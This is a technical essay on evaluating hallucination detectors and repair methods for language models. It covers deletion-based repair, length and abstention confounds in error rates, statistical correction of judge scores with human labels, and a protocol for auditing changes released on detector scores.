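When an assistant answers from retrieved documents, its developer can add a step that finds unsupported claims in a draft and removes or corrects them. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of doing this. They took 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked unsupported passages by hand, and ran a detector that flagged 916 of them. A program split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and the language model Qwen-2.5-32B estimated how likely the source was to support each one. The 3,014 claims that scored below 50% went on to repair:

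- Deletion removes the claim.
- Replacement substitutes the closest passage from the source, or deletes the claim if that passage fails a further check.
- Rewriting asks a model to rephrase the claim, and falls back on replacement and then deletion if the new version fails.

In one answer, a claim gave the date of a woman's arrest and the prison term she could face. The source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the prison term.

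Three judge models from different families then looked for unsupported content in the results.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with unsupported content, according to Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| According to Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| According to Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

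Deletion did best according to every judge, and it kept the least, at 64% of the text compared with 80% for rewriting.

The design almost guarantees agreement on the order, so that agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Replacement and rewriting keep all the text that deletion keeps and add more. A judge that marks down an answer for a single unsupported passage will therefore rarely mark down the shorter version and pass the longer one.

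The size of the gain is also uncertain. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 points with Qwen as the judge and by 4 with Gemma. Qwen had also selected the claims for repair, so it was partly evaluating its own choices. Gemma flagged nearly everything, which left little room for the rate to fall. On the unedited answers, the judges' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.03 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

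Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the human annotations, which give a better idea of what deletion removed. Deletion removed 1,035 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and 1,549 that they had not. If the annotations are right, the supported share rose from 83% to 96%, while the number of supported claims fell by 27%, from 5,715 to 4,166. The true loss is probably smaller, because *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many unsupported passages unmarked, so some of the 1,549 claims were also unsupported.

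The same doubt applies to the finding that repair edited 83.5% of the answers that were annotated as clean but flagged by the detector, apparently by mistake. With deletion, each edited answer lost 2.7 claims on average. There were only 176 of these flagged answers, and the detector did not flag another 1,581 clean ones, so the system changed about 8% of all the clean answers in the test. The judges also found fault with 74% to 98% of the 176 before any repair. Either the annotators missed many errors or the judges are too strict, and we can't tell which from these data.

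None of the judges' scores could have shown the loss of true claims, because a judge reads only the text that remains. Even an empty answer would get a perfect score. Statisticians call a similar problem in medical trials truncation by death. Only survivors can fill in a quality-of-life questionnaire, so if a drug killed the sickest patients, the average score would rise even if nobody felt better.

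Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a developer could make a repair system look as good as they liked by deleting more text. Counting the retained text only partly solves this. In one restaurant description, the replacement step swapped a claim about the ambiance for a sentence about the menu, which counted as retained content.

### New models as interventions

Releasing a new model is also an intervention, with the previous model as the control arm. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in ChatGPT. The system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report published with a release, gives factual error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. A language model with web access graded the answers. OpenAI reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. Alongside these figures, it does not report how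 often the grader agrees with people, how many claims the answers contained or how often the models declined to answer.

The number of claims matters because OpenAI set out to make the answers more focused. The launch announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), compares two replies to someone who wants to cycle to a San Francisco beach without getting soaked. The older model's reply covers temperatures, gusts, fog and clothing, and ends with an official warning about surf and rip currents. The new model's reply covers rain and wind and recommends a light layer. OpenAI considers the new reply stronger, and most cyclists would probably agree, though someone planning to swim might have wanted the warning. A grader that checks only for errors would give no credit for it.

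Shorter answers alone probably don't explain the improvement. OpenAI found that responses with at least one error were 68% less common on financial, medical and legal prompts. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the system card reports that average answer length fell by 21%, from 1,922 to 1,514 characters. If the number of claims fell by the same proportion and each remaining claim was as likely to be wrong as before, the share of responses with an error would fall by at most 21%. The HealthBench score, unadjusted for length, rose slightly from 50.9 to 52.1, so the shorter answers don't seem to have lost much that the test rewards.

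The number of true claims lost is still unknown. If 5% of claims were false before and 2% afterwards, cutting 100 claims to 79 would remove about 3 false claims and 18 true ones.

The choice of prompts can also flatter a new model. One of OpenAI's three sets contains conversations in which users flagged factual errors by earlier models. It over-represents those models' weak spots, so a new model with just as many weak spots elsewhere would look better. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. On user-flagged conversations, the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged error significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did, but made only slightly fewer errors overall. The August result is more convincing because the improvement was about as large on a set meant to represent ordinary fact-heavy conversations. This kind of grader also does not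 favour every new release. When OpenAI used one on GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better.

Changes in answer length can exaggerate an improvement or, when answers get longer, hide it. According to a newsletter post by karozieminski, OpenAI found that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were right about 23% more often than those by GPT-5.4, but its answers as a whole were only 3% better because they contained more claims.

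OpenAI has published more informative figures before. Its 2025 chart for GPT-5, based on ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, showed the number of correct claims as well as the error rates. The last column below can be calculated approximately from the other two.

| Model | Claims that are wrong | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
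| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

In these figures from OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3, with little loss of correct claims. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the average number of errors per response fell by less than 0.5, while the average number of correct claims fell by almost one.

Tests with short answers make refusals easier to see. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that after an October 2025 update, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. The share of questions the model declined therefore fell from about 5% to 4%, which explains little of either change.

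Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of wrong answers in a multilingual test, at 12.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the model's system card. The model also replied "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions, so it answered at most a third correctly. The summary calls this well calibrated. That may be true, but confirming it would require testing how well the model does on the "Unsure" questions when told to guess.

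The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the last definition in the SimpleQA table, the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly. On its AA-Omniscience test, karozieminski reports, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%. Out of 100 questions, it got 57 right and 37 wrong, and declined 6. If it learned the answers to those 6, its hallucination rate would rise to 100% with the same 37 wrong answers.

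Readers need the accuracy figure to interpret such a change. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes both measures in its latest overall index, weighting accuracy at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%. If those weights applied to the plain percentages, learning the 6 answers would still lower the index by 0.1 points.

### When saying less is a real improvement

OpenAI argues that errors are worse than abstentions, and that rankings based on accuracy alone encourage guessing. A reader who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but may act on a wrong one. If the true endpoint is the number of false statements that reach users, deleting claims and refusing to answer are legitimate ways to reduce it.

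How much a false claim costs, compared with the value of a true one, decides the matter. Let c be that cost, with a true claim worth 1. A change that loses some true claims and removes some false ones is worthwhile if

c > true claims lost / false claims removed

The same calculation works for whole answers to short questions.

| Change | True lost | False removed | Worthwhile if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
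| Cutting the 20-claim answer to 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Repair by deletion, by the human annotations | 1,549 | 1,035 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions | 2 | 49 | 0.04 |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking, per response | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, per response | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good (c = 1), only the changes from o4-mini and o3 are improvements. If it does three times as much harm (c = 3), all five changes are. A legal research tool might justify a c of 10, and a brainstorming tool a c below 1. The developer has to choose c before seeing the results, because the data on gpt-5-main support opposite conclusions at c = 1 and c = 3.

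The calculation treats all true claims as equally valuable. The reader loses nothing when irrelevant ones are removed, so a developer who counts only correct and relevant facts should leave them out of the "true lost" column.

### Figures to report beside the score

For short questions, the shares of right, wrong and declined answers are enough to calculate every rate discussed above. For long answers, a developer should report the average number of supported and unsupported claims per prompt, with a declined prompt counting as zero of each. A reader can then work out both the precision and the break-even cost. A few other figures deal with problems that these counts leave open:

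- **The abstention rate for long answers.** The same average number of claims can come from shorter answers or from more refusals.
- **Results on prompts that both versions answered.** Comparing only these removes much of the apparent gain from declining hard questions.
- **A measure of usefulness that does not come from the detector.** Mulakkayala and colleagues recommend that several people rate the same outputs for support, completeness, helpfulness and fluency, without knowing which method produced them.
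- **Answer length, and an adjusted score where length affects the result.** For HealthBench, OpenAI runs several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much length alone raises the score. It then adjusts each result to a standard length of 2,000 characters and prints the unadjusted score and the average length beside it. A developer could treat the share of responses with an error in the same way.
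- **The grader's agreement with people, separately for each version.** The grader may be less accurate on one version's answers, as in the earlier worked example.

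## Calibrating the score and auditing it in use

A developer who knows how often a grader disagrees with people can use that rate to correct a detector score. A few hundred reference labels are enough to do this, and a fresh batch can show whether the correction still works after the system changes.

### Correcting a hallucination rate

The simplest correction is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists who have many cheap machine-learning predictions and a few expensive measurements. Suppose a detector has scored N claims, and people have labelled n more, drawn at random from the same collection. Let f be 1 if the detector flags a claim and 0 if it passes it, and let Y be 1 if the label is "false" and 0 if it is "true". Then

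estimated share of false claims = average f over the N unlabelled claims − average of (f − Y) over the n labelled claims

The first average is the ordinary flag rate. The second is the detector's average error, which the formula subtracts. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

In the treated arm of the earlier worked example, 25% of the claims were false but the detector flagged only 16.25%. Suppose the detector has scored 10,000 of these claims and people label another 400. In a typical sample, 100 of the 400 would be false and the detector would flag 65 of the 400, so the average of f − Y is −8.75 points. The estimated share of false claims is then 16.25% + 8.75% = 25%, give or take 3.9 points.

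The method assumes nothing about the detector's accuracy, but it requires labels from a random sample of the claims the estimate describes and a detector that was not tuned on those labels. A developer comparing two arms therefore has to label some claims from each.

In this example the detector hardly helped. The 400 labels alone would have given the same estimate with a margin of 4.2 points, and a worse detector could have made the margin wider than that. A tuned version of the formula avoids this by giving the detector a weight, λ:

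estimate = average Y over the labelled claims + λ × (average f over the unlabelled claims − average f over the labelled claims)

If the labelled sample contains more flagged claims than the rest of the collection, it probably also contains more false ones, and the last term corrects for that. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that with a suitable λ, the variance is never larger than with the labels alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that for yes-or-no verdicts, the best λ makes the estimate as precise in large samples as any standard method could. In the worked example, the best λ is about 0.6, and using it shrinks the margin to 3.6 points.

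### Do labels make the detector pointless?

If a developer must label claims from both arms anyway, the detector may seem superfluous. How much it adds depends on its accuracy. For a good one, take the figures in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which compared the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with human labels on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions. The model missed 0.46% of the wrong answers and flagged 8.5% of the right ones. (The comparison left out 147 answers that the model had first judged wrong and then, on a second look, right, so its usual accuracy may be lower.)

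The table assumes 400 labels, 10,000 unlabelled claims and the best λ.

| Detector | Margin with labels alone | Margin with labels and detector | Labels needed for the same margin without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, treated arm (25% false) | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | About 550 |
| GPT-5-mini's error rates (20% false) | 3.9 points | 2.3 points | About 1,150 |

Even the weaker detector can make an inconclusive result conclusive. With 400 labels per arm in the worked example, the labels alone would typically put the change in truthfulness between a loss of 10.8 points and a gain of 0.8. Adding the detector's outputs narrows that to a loss of between 0.3 and 9.7 points, which is enough to conclude that the answers got worse. For an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point loss, the developer would need about 740 labels per arm with the detector, compared with 1,090 without it.

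The objection is partly right, because in a single comparison that uses a mediocre detector, the estimate depends mostly on the labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it judges, correcting its bias can at best halve the number of labels needed. A developer who wants to save more has to reuse labels from one system to evaluate others, which requires a stronger assumption.

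### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, reuses labels in this way and then tests whether it was safe to do so:

1. Score all the outputs of a base system with a cheap judge, and buy reference labels for a small random sample of them.
2. Fit a curve that converts a score into an expected label. The curve may rise or stay flat but never fall.
3. Score the outputs of each new system, convert the scores with the curve, and average the results.
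4. Label a few outputs from each new system and subtract the curve's prediction from each label. The average of these differences, called residuals, should be zero.

Suppose that, in the second step, answers scoring 60 have an average label of 0.55, those scoring 70 have 0.51, and those scoring 80 have 0.70. The dip at 70 is probably noise, so if the groups are the same size, the curve assigns 0.53 to scores of both 60 and 70. A more elaborate version also accounts for answer length, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality.

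If the average residual in a new system is clearly different from zero, the curve does not transport to that system. The developer can then fit a new curve from the system's own labels or decline to report an absolute score for it. Requiring an average residual of zero is a weaker condition than Prentice's, because errors in opposite directions may cancel. A curve could overestimate truthfulness on medical questions, underestimate it on history questions, and still pass, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing subgroups and score ranges separately where those matter.

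### The benchmark results

A test of the method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five systems answered each prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system built to give confusing and unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap OpenAI model, supplied the scores.

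At its best setting, with labels for 5% of the base system's answers, the method put 99% of the pairs of systems in the right order and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling everything. Its average across all the sample sizes and labelling rates tested was 94%, against 91% for the uncorrected scores. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad system, which should be easy to rank.

The correction mattered much more for absolute scores. In 50 repeated runs, the 95% confidence intervals around the uncorrected averages never contained the true value. Even after correction, intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time, because a curve based on few labels is uncertain. Refitting the curve on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and adding the average residual to the estimate, raised coverage to about 95%. These coverage figures exclude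 the unhelpful system.

That system failed the residual test because the curve overrated its answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three new systems passed. The failing system still ranked last, so the curve would not have misled a developer who only wanted to know which system was worst. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065, which suggests that no model should grade its own output without such a check.

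GPT-5 supplied all the reference labels in the main benchmark, and it graded general answer quality, not factuality. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can correct a cheap OpenAI model's scores to agree with those of an expensive one. If both models give a false answer the same high score, the residual is zero and the test passes. We don't yet know how well the method predicts the verdicts of people who check claims against sources.

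Human labels would also raise the cost. The $4.05 excludes labels for the residual tests, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 of these per system. At GPT-5's prices, 200 labels for each of the four new systems would add less than $2. At the $4 per answer mentioned earlier for human checking, those 800 labels would cost $3,200. The 250 labels used to fit the curve would cost another $1,000, while all the judge's scores would still cost $3.50.

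### How much the residual test can detect

An average residual of −0.31 is very large, and smaller failures take more labels to detect. In the worked example, the control arm's curve predicts that 84.8% of the treated arm's claims are true, but only 75% are, so the average residual is −9.8 points. If we treat the curve as exact, a test with 50 labels would miss this error slightly more than half the time. The developer would need about 110 labels for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 1,200 for the same chance of detecting a 3-point error.

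The curve can also fail when the detector's accuracy hasn't changed, for the same reason Prentice's criterion can. In the earlier example, where an intervention cut the share of false claims from 20% to 10%, the control arm's curve would estimate truthfulness at 84.3% instead of 90%.

An older method starts from the detector's error rates instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to language models. With k for the share of true claims that the detector passes and c for the share of false claims that it catches, as before,

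truthfulness = (pass rate + c − 1) / (k + c − 1)

In that example the pass rate is 83%, k is 0.9 and c is 0.8, so the formula correctly gives 0.63 / 0.70 = 90%.

Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on human preferences between pairs of answers. When they gave the labelled sample a different mix of outcomes from the test data, their own method was wrong by up to 14 points and the older one by less than 1. When the mixes matched, the older method's typical error was 6.1 points, compared with 0.4 for theirs. The older method ignores gradations in the judge's score, and dividing by k + c − 1 magnifies noise.

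Neither method works if the intervention changes the detector's accuracy. In the worked example, the treated arm's true figure is 75%, but the curve gives 84.8% and the error-rate formula gives 91.1%. Detecting this problem requires labels from the treated arm.

### Combining several detectors

Detectors miss different errors, so a combination of them may track the truth more closely than any one does. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) worked out how to combine surrogates in economics, where a government may want to know how job training affects employment years later but has only early records. Their surrogate index is the expected value of the true endpoint, given the surrogates and whatever else investigators know about a case beforehand. For detectors, that could be the probability that a claim is true given a claim checker's verdict, a repeated-sampling score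 and the topic. The developer estimates this probability from labelled data, without having to choose a weight for each detector by hand, and compares its average in the two arms.

Athey and colleagues tested the idea on a training programme at four sites in California. They used three sites to estimate how employment and earnings in the first six quarters relate to later employment, then applied that relation to Riverside, the fourth. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual outcomes, because the index leaves out changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

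The method assumes that the two arms are comparable, that the surrogates together satisfy Prentice's criterion, and that the surrogates relate to the outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. Without outcome data from the new experiment, no test can show that all three assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched real outcomes in several studies. A developer can check sooner by labelling some of the new answers.

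Their example of a surrogate failing is online advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people uninterested in the product. Also measuring the time visitors spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because clickbait increases that time less than it increases clicks. Similarly, a second detector helps if it detects mistakes that the first one misses.

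If both miss them, the index fails too. The invented example below has 1,000 claims in each arm, and the index uses the truth rates from the control arm.

| Verdicts of detectors A and B | Share true in control arm | Claims in control arm | Claims in treated arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 97% | 700 | 800 |
| Only B flags | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| Only A flags | 60% | 100 | 70 |
| Both flag | 10% | 100 | 60 |

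The index rises from 81.9% to 87.3%. But suppose the intervention taught the model to make fluent errors that neither detector flags, so that only 700 of the 800 claims in the top row are true. If the other rates are unchanged, truthfulness falls 2.2 points to 79.7%, even though the index rises 5.4 points.

Detectors are likely to make the same mistakes when they are all language models or all search the same websites. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement only makes the verdict look more certain. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) warn that averaging judges can amplify errors caused by a shared bias toward long or polished answers.

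CARE tries to separate quality from biases the judges share, without using labels, and it reduced errors by up to 26.8% on 12 benchmarks. It normally assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores have in common. If the judges all respond more to polish than to truth, the method will treat polish as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings in such cases.

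Correcting for a suspected bias without labels can also make a judge's scores less useful. In one collection of summaries in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), people rated longer summaries higher, so removing the effect of length from a judge's scores lowered its success at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. Landesberg and Narayan used labels to determine how length should count, and their ranking accuracy rose from 91.8% to 94.4%.

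### After changes start shipping on the score

Suppose a developer has a well-tested threshold and releases any change that raises the score by more than that, without collecting labels. Only changes with middling scores are then labelled. If the largest score gains stop corresponding to better answers, perhaps because the team has learned what the detector scores highly, the labelled data may not show it.

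Schultzberg simulated this situation. In each period, a team considered 150 changes and released about 19 on the score alone, with a promised 10% risk that a release would not help. After the sixth period, the relation between score and outcome changed so that beyond a gain of 2 points, higher scores went with slightly worse outcomes. The actual failure rate rose to 31%, or about six failed releases per period. A statistical monitor that used only the changes the team still tested detected the shift in 1.7% of runs.

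Schultzberg's remedy is to measure the real effect of a random share of releases anyway. When the team audited 40% of them, the same monitor caught the problem in 96% of the runs, typically three or four periods after it began, and raised a false alarm in 2.5%. The audits can run while the change is in use, so they need not delay it.

The releases to audit, like the claims to label, must be chosen at random so that they represent the rest. In Schultzberg's running example, changes that pass the threshold should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a much smaller average improvement in the audited releases would suggest a problem.

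The team also has to act on what the audits find. After the relation changed, the simulated team made 59 bad releases without audits. It made 31 when it used audits to update its threshold regularly but kept releasing changes based on the score, and 23 when it stopped all score-based releases once the monitor raised an alarm. By then no threshold could have brought the failure rate below 21%, so adjusting the threshold could not solve the problem.

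An audit rate of 40% requires many labels. At the 360 labels per arm estimated earlier for a single intervention, seven or eight audits per period would take about 5,500 labels. Schultzberg does not specify the best rate. Teams that release few changes need a higher rate to collect enough evidence, and they may do better to label every change.

### The precedent of accelerated approval

Drug regulators have used a similar arrangement for decades. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was approved this way.

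Experts disagree about how well accelerated approval has worked. In 2018, FDA staff led by Julia Beaver reviewed 93 uses of cancer drugs that had received it over 25 years. They counted benefit as confirmed for 55%, after a median of 3.4 years, and 5% had been withdrawn. A year later, Bishal Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Aaron Kesselheim reviewed the same 93 and found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19. For 39 others, the confirmatory trials had again shown improvement in a surrogate, which for 19 of them was the same surrogate as before. In a 2024 analysis of 46 later approvals, Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff found that 63% had become regular approvals, but only 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life.

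Defenders reply that people with fatal diseases cannot wait for perfect evidence. Imatinib, which turned a deadly leukaemia into a manageable condition for most patients, received accelerated approval in 2001. Defenders accept some withdrawals as a consequence of faster approval, and argue that a system in which no drug ever failed its confirmatory trial would be keeping good drugs from patients for too long. Survival can also be hard to measure, because patients in the control arm often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse.

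The stronger complaint is that a drug can stay on the market for years after it fails its confirmatory trial. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A large confirmatory trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

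Developers of language models have less excuse for delay, since people can label answers in days. But they could repeat each of these mistakes by confirming one detector's result with another detector, or by leaving a change in place while they argue about an unfavorable audit.

### Errors in the labels

Everything so far treats reference labels as the truth. Prediction-powered inference estimates the average label, so it inherits the labellers' mistakes.

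Labelling errors, like a detector's errors, shrink the measured difference between the arms but preserve its sign if they are equally common in both. If they are more common in one arm, they can hide or reverse the difference. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 5% of true claims as false in both arms, but catch 95% of the false claims in the control arm and only 80% in the treated arm, because the writing there is more fluent. In the worked example, the measured share of false claims would be 23% in the control arm and 23.75% in the treated arm, which would hide most of the loss. If labellers caught only 75% in the treated arm, the loss would look like a small gain.

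Human labels are therefore a surrogate too, though usually a better one. Labellers can open the sources, and a developer can hide which arm a claim came from. Fluent writing can still persuade labellers who don't know the arm, but checking each claim against a source before judging it should help. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) took roughly this approach. Its annotators first compared each of 900 answers with reference answers, then consulted outside sources if they still couldn't decide. The paper based all its results on the first annotator's labels and used a second annotator's to estimate reliability.

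A developer can also have an expert settle the disagreements. Another check is to plant claims known to be false, some in each arm's style, and see whether labellers catch them equally often. If they don't, the difference shows how far to distrust the comparison. Labellers' mistakes are not a reason to prefer the detector, because its errors would remain unknown without labels of some kind.

### A testing protocol

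A developer who wants to use a detector score as evidence of truthfulness could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the true endpoint before seeing any results, including how refusals and irrelevant claims count and how much worse a false claim is than a missing true one.
2. Define the class of interventions that the test will cover, such as changes to retrieval. Fix the detector's model, instructions, threshold and source of evidence. Training on the detector's own score belongs in a separate class, and every such change needs labels.
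3. Choose the largest loss of truthfulness that would be tolerable, and calculate how many labels it takes to rule that out. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software. A pilot with about 100 labels per arm can supply rough error rates for the calculation.
4. Run both versions on the same new prompts, score every answer, and get blind labels for a random sample of claims from each arm. Have two people label part of the sample independently.
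5. Estimate truthfulness in each arm with the tuned formula, and report the difference with its confidence interval. If several claims come from one prompt, calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts.
6. If an earlier curve or index exists, test its average residual in the treated arm, both overall and by topic. If it fails, use this experiment's own labels for the decision and refit the curve before relying on it again.
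7. Release the change if the interval rules out the loss chosen in step 3. To announce an improvement, require the whole interval to lie above zero. If the result is unclear, buy more labels up to a limit set in advance. Someone who keeps adding labels and stops as soon as the result looks good will too often approve a change that does not help.
8. Keep the results of every experiment, including the failures. Release changes on the score alone only when there are enough labelled interventions of the same class to estimate a surrogate threshold effect, and only when the score rises by more than that.
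9. Audit a random share of those releases with labels from both arms. Before the first one, decide what audit result will end the practice, and use a monitor that allows for repeated looks at the data. Name the person who will act on it.
10. When the alarm sounds, go back to labelling every change, and reverse any release whose own audit shows a loss. Do the same relabelling when the detector, its evidence source or the kind of intervention changes, until new labels support a new threshold.
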